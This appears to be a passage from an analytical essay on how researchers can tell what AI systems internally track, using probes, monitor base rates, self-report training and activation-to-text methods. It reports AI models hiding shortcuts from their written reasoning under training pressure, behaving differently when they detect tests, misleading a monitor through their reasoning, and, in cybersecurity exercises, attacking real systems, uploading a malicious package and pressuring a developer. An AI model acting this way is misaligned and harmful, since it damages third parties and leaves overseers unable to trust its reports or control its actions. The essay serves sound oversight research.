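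The evidence that behaviour depends on inner states is as good for tool calls as for many game-playing agents, but weaker for inner descriptions of a situation. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three language models play games with hidden information, including a form of poker. In four of five comparisons, probes recovered the hidden facts better than the models could state them. But steering these states only weakly affected the models' moves, and playing optimally on the probes' readings would have earned more than the models did in about 95 per cent of games. The GPT-OSS-20B maps also fitted only some of that model's moves. Sobotka and colleagues found a similar pattern in models without the later training, so it probably doesn't come from reinforcement.

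Whether a language model's states still work when their objects are absent depends on what we take those objects to be. A state that stands for the city of Warsaw passes this test trivially, because the city never acts on the model while it answers. If the state instead stands for the word "Warsaw" in the prompt, its object is present throughout, and attention can return to it at any time. The blind navigation agents are a better case of weak decoupling because we know what they had lost contact with. The nearest equivalent for a language model is an opponent's hidden card, which appears nowhere in the prompt.

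Some language models also learn to predict the result of an action. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) used reinforcement to train models to write down the next state of their environment, including a customer's likely reply. These predictions are closer to MuZero's imagined moves, but they are text, and we would still have to show that the model's choice of action depends on them.

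Language models may be better placed to detect their own errors, because they can revise an answer before giving it. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason through a series of inner states without writing anything down. In 32 per cent of cases, the leading answer stayed the same for at least three steps and then changed. The abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question 72 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, and the models were more accurate when they switched. The switches resemble error correction, although only 52 per cent ended at the right answer. The study also doesn't identify a state that registers the error, so a slower process may simply have overtaken a faster one. There is also no evidence that reinforcement produced this behaviour.

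Explanations without representations are harder to rule out for language models than for the corridor agent. We can list every run the agent was trained on and test it on a new one. We seldom know whether a question is new to a model trained on much of the internet, so an answer that seems to need an inner map may already appear in its training text. Small closed worlds such as Othello avoid this problem because researchers can withhold a known part of the game from training, but a result there doesn't show how a chatbot answers questions about Poland.

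## State what a verdict allows one to say about what an AI system tracks

The claim that an AI system "tracks" something can rest on anything from a successful probe to a full set of tests. A report is clearer if it gives each test's result separately, because the results support different predictions.

| Finding | What it allows us to do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode the quantity | Detect the quantity in situations like those we recorded | Whether the system uses it |
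| The system uses the state | Change behaviour by editing the state | What the state stands for, and what will happen in new situations |
| The system succeeds because the state matches the world | Predict success or failure in new situations, depending on whether the match holds there | Whether the state works without its object |
| The state works when its object is absent | Predict behaviour that relies on memory or planning | Whether the state is accurate at those times |
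| The state can be wrong | Explain failures by what the state misrepresents, and predict related ones | Whether the system can detect the error |

A system can pass a later test in this table and fail an earlier one. On Shea's account, the smelling agent's unit s can misrepresent food, but it doesn't work when there is nothing to smell. A single score for "how well the system represents food" would hide this difference.

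A report on the corridor agent might say that h tracks the agent's cell, or equally its distance from the food, on runs that start in cell 1 and where every push moves the agent one cell. It would add that editing h changes where the agent eats, and that the agent will eat in the wrong cell if a push slips. A report on a larger network should also list the situations researchers tested.

### What an alarm means

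Suppose a developer has a probe that reads "this is a test" from a language model's activations. It catches 95 per cent of tests and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other episodes. If 100 out of 10,000 episodes are tests, the probe flags 95 of them, along with 495 of the other 9,900. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16 per cent, are right:

P(test | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

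The same probe would look far better in a study where half the episodes were tests, because 95 per cent of the episodes it flagged would be tests. Even when tests are rare, the absence of a flag is informative, since only 5 of the 9,410 unflagged episodes are tests.

A second probe with the same error rates would help if its errors were independent of the first one's. About 78 per cent of the episodes that both probes flagged would then be tests. But if both probes read the same activations, the same features will probably cause errors in both.

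So far we have treated the probe as a way of finding tests. But developers usually know which episodes are tests, and want to know whether the model behaves differently in them. For this purpose, a false alarm could mean either that the probe misread the model's activations or that the model misrepresented a real episode as a test. We can't tell which from the probe's error rates.

It can help to know whether the model uses the pattern that the probe reads. Suppose researchers remove that pattern and rerun all 590 flagged episodes. If the model always behaves as before, the pattern may reflect only something that tests tend to have in common, such as tidy instructions. But suppose the model now behaves as it does in unflagged episodes in 80 of the 95 tests and 400 of the 495 other episodes, while removing random patterns has almost no effect. Only 16 per cent of the flagged episodes are tests,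 but in 480 of the 590, or 81 per cent, the alarm correctly indicates that this internal state is affecting the model's behaviour. In 400 of those cases, the model was acting as though a real episode were a test.

### Reading what the model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it is easier than training a probe. The text can guide the action, because the model computes each new token from the earlier ones. But training can change what a model writes about its actions without improving the actions.

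Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of getting the reward without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

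In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. In the penalised run, someone who relied on the reasoning to find shortcuts would have missed about one in nine at the start of training and more than one in three at the end. The reasoning still revealed most of them, so it remained useful, but its early reliability was a poor predictor of its later reliability. A probe could become less reliable in a similar way if developers penalised a model for what the probe reads.

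### Training an agent to report its own states

Another option is to train an agent to report what it is tracking. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, tried this with agents trained by reward. They distinguished correlational faithfulness, where the agent's behaviour fits the report, from causal faithfulness, where changing the report makes the agent behave in line with the new version. An ordinary probe can't be causally faithful, because nothing in the agent depends on the probe's output.

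Their agent moved around five simulated rooms. Each of the four outer rooms held a duck with a made-up label such as "dax", and the agent earned a reward for reaching the duck with the label it had been asked to find. The labels usually stayed in the same rooms between trials, so remembering their locations helped the agent. At each step, the agent also produced a message about which room each label was in. The researchers trained these messages against the true locations.

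Feeding the message back into the agent made almost no difference to its behaviour, because its memory already contained the same information. Roy and colleagues therefore reset the memory to its state at the start of the episode during some of the training but left the message intact, so the agent had to use the message to find the right duck. After this training, if the researchers inserted a message that named a random room, the agent was much more likely to go there. The method worked less well when the messages were sentences.

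This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, but the researchers had to reset the agent's memory whenever they inserted a message. The experiment shows that the agent follows the message when it has no other information. It doesn't show what the agent would do if the message conflicted with its memory. The training also needed correct answers, which researchers have for where the ducks are but not for how a language model represents its situation.

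Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for correct answers. They train one language model to describe another model's activations in words, and a second to rebuild the activations from the description. If h is the original list of activations and ĥ the rebuilt one, training tries to reduce

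‖h − ĥ‖²

A description that captures more of what is in the activations should make them easier to rebuild. But this training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and some are false. For example, a description of activations from a text about a dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. The describing model also starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it might add plausible guesses of its own.

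Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions identify anything the model uses. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time, so the description captured part of a plan that guided its writing.

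Anthropic also used the method to check Opus 4.6 before release. Some descriptions indicated that the model was in a test, although it hadn't written this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that they can't check these descriptions against what the model believed, but they showed that such descriptions were more common in tests than in real conversations, and became less common when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. These checks support the claim that researchers can decode something related to being in a test. To show that it affects how the model behaves in tests, they would need an edit like the one with the rhyme.

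According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the method gave this signal on 26 per cent of the problems in a coding benchmark and on less than 1 per cent of real conversations. If 1 per cent of all episodes were tests like these, 10,000 episodes would produce 26 correct alarms and fewer than 99 false ones, so a little over a fifth of the alarms would be right. The method misses about three quarters of the tests, but it gives so few false alarms that this share is slightly higher than the invented probe's.

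### Whether Claude tracked that its surroundings were real

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic initially said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic withdrew this explanation because it had rested only on what Claude said it believed.

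In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model clearly treated what it saw as a sign of the real internet in only about 1 per cent of its actions. Yet fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece, judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but this doesn't tell us whether any of its states represented its surroundings as real during the attack.

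Anthropic looked for such a state by turning the model's activations into text. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19 per cent) the text from its activations indicated that the environment was real. To interpret that figure, we would need to know how often the same method indicates that a simulated environment is real. Using a second method, Anthropic found activity associated with words like "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in matched text. Anthropic regards both results as only weakly suggestive.

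To find out what the model's actions depended on, the researchers edited the record of the incident and let the model continue from there. In one experiment, they added signs that the environment was real just before the model committed to the upload. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent, as often as before. Only a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload to in 22 per cent of reruns.

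Mythos 5's words therefore changed in response to hints that its surroundings were real, but its actions changed only when the text made this unambiguous. These edits changed what the model read, so they don't show whether the state behind the 19 per cent had any effect. On the graded report, there is weak evidence that researchers could decode from Mythos 5's activations whether its surroundings were real, and no good evidence that a state standing for this guided the attack.

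The other two models differed from Mythos 5. The actions of one, an unreleased research model, depended on the claims about reality in its reasoning. It had wrongly concluded that the internet it could reach was a replica, but it stopped its attack after recognising a real company. When Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of runs. It always stopped when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that its surroundings were real, and never when the statement was that they were simulated.

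Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of reruns in which it acted against the target from about 69 to 23 per cent. Opus 4.7 seems to have tracked that the company was real, but anyone who predicted from this that it would stop would have been wrong, because its behaviour depended on whether it appeared to have permission.

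Training may help explain why recognising reality had so little influence on Mythos 5. In about 0.025 per cent of its reinforcement learning episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying, correctly, that it was in a simulation. The websites and applications in those episodes were fake. Reward in such episodes can't give a state the function of distinguishing real systems from fake ones, because the episodes contain no real systems. Other parts of training might have given a state that function, and Anthropic found no single cause of the model's biased reasoning.

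Mythos 5's written reasoning about its situation also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors about what the model was doing. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read that reasoning, but about 50 per cent when the researchers removed it.

### Better training or awareness of being tested

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports on a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 pressured a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being tested.

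To find out whether the newer models behave better than Mythos 5 because they recognize the test or because they were trained better, researchers would have to find the state that marks an episode as a test, suppress it, and run the test again. Evidence that a model can detect tests wouldn't be enough, since a better-trained model might detect them too. If the newer models behaved like Mythos 5 with the state suppressed, awareness of the test would explain much of the improvement. If they still behaved well, better training would be the more likely explanation.

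The researchers would also have to be careful about what the state represents. "Someone is checking my behaviour" should make a model more cautious, whereas "nothing here is real" may make it less cautious. In Anthropic's own simulated version of the hacking exercise, the two newer models took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, and only after writing that the environment was simulated. A probe for "this is a test" might respond to both ideas, and suppressing them together could leave behaviour unchanged overall because their effects cancel out, even if each effect is large.

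### Belief, understanding and consciousness

Descriptions of this research often go beyond what was measured. Anthropic, summarising the method for general readers, writes of "what Claude thinks but doesn't say". But a state can pass all five tests without being a belief. We usually expect a belief to combine with many other beliefs and goals, and to stay fairly stable when someone rephrases a question. The corridor agent's h does only one thing, yet it passes the tests, at least if we read it as tracking the agent's cell.

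Mythos 5's answers about its situation were not very stable. When the researchers described a question about real-world harm as private, the model acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. When it acknowledged a small chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it went back in 56 per cent of cases to saying that the environment was certainly simulated. Calling this self-deception would assume that the model had a belief to deceive itself about. The answers fit equally well with a model that has no settled view and responds to the wording of each question.

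To understand a fact, a system must work out what follows from it in many situations. At one point, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and would not be acceptable. That is part of understanding what it would mean for the surroundings to be real, but the model did not apply it consistently. Passing the tests also gives us no reason to think that a system is conscious, because none of them measures whether a system has experiences, and the corridor agent can pass them with one number.

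### Whether engineers can ignore the conditions

An engineer might reply that none of these distinctions matter in practice. A monitor is useful if its error rates are low enough, and an edit is useful if it changes behaviour in the right way, whether or not the state "represents" anything. If conditions change, the engineer can measure the error rates again.

This is a good argument when engineers can test a system under the conditions in which people will use it, but often they can't. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no intended solution within its limits, so nobody could have looked up a monitor's error rate for that situation. To predict how a state will behave in an untested situation, engineers need some idea of what the state tracks and why the system relies on it.

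Suppose the corridor's floor becomes slippery, so that each push fails to move the agent one time in ten. An engineer who uses h to predict when the agent will eat is still right every time. But an engineer who uses h to find out which cell the agent is in will be wrong at the end of about 27 per cent of runs, because all three pushes succeed in only 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, of them. Both engineers had perfect results on the old floor. To predict which of them would start making errors, they would have to know that h follows the agent's pushes and matches its cell only while every push works.

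Engineers can still leave out conditions that don't affect their purpose. If a monitor runs only while the thing it monitors is present, they needn't test whether the state works when that thing is absent. If the food never moves, they needn't decide whether h stands for place or distance. They can also avoid the word "representation". Geiger and colleagues argue that questions about representation are best pursued in connection with generalisation and prediction. Engineers already have to answer those questions when they decide whether a monitor will work outside the laboratory.
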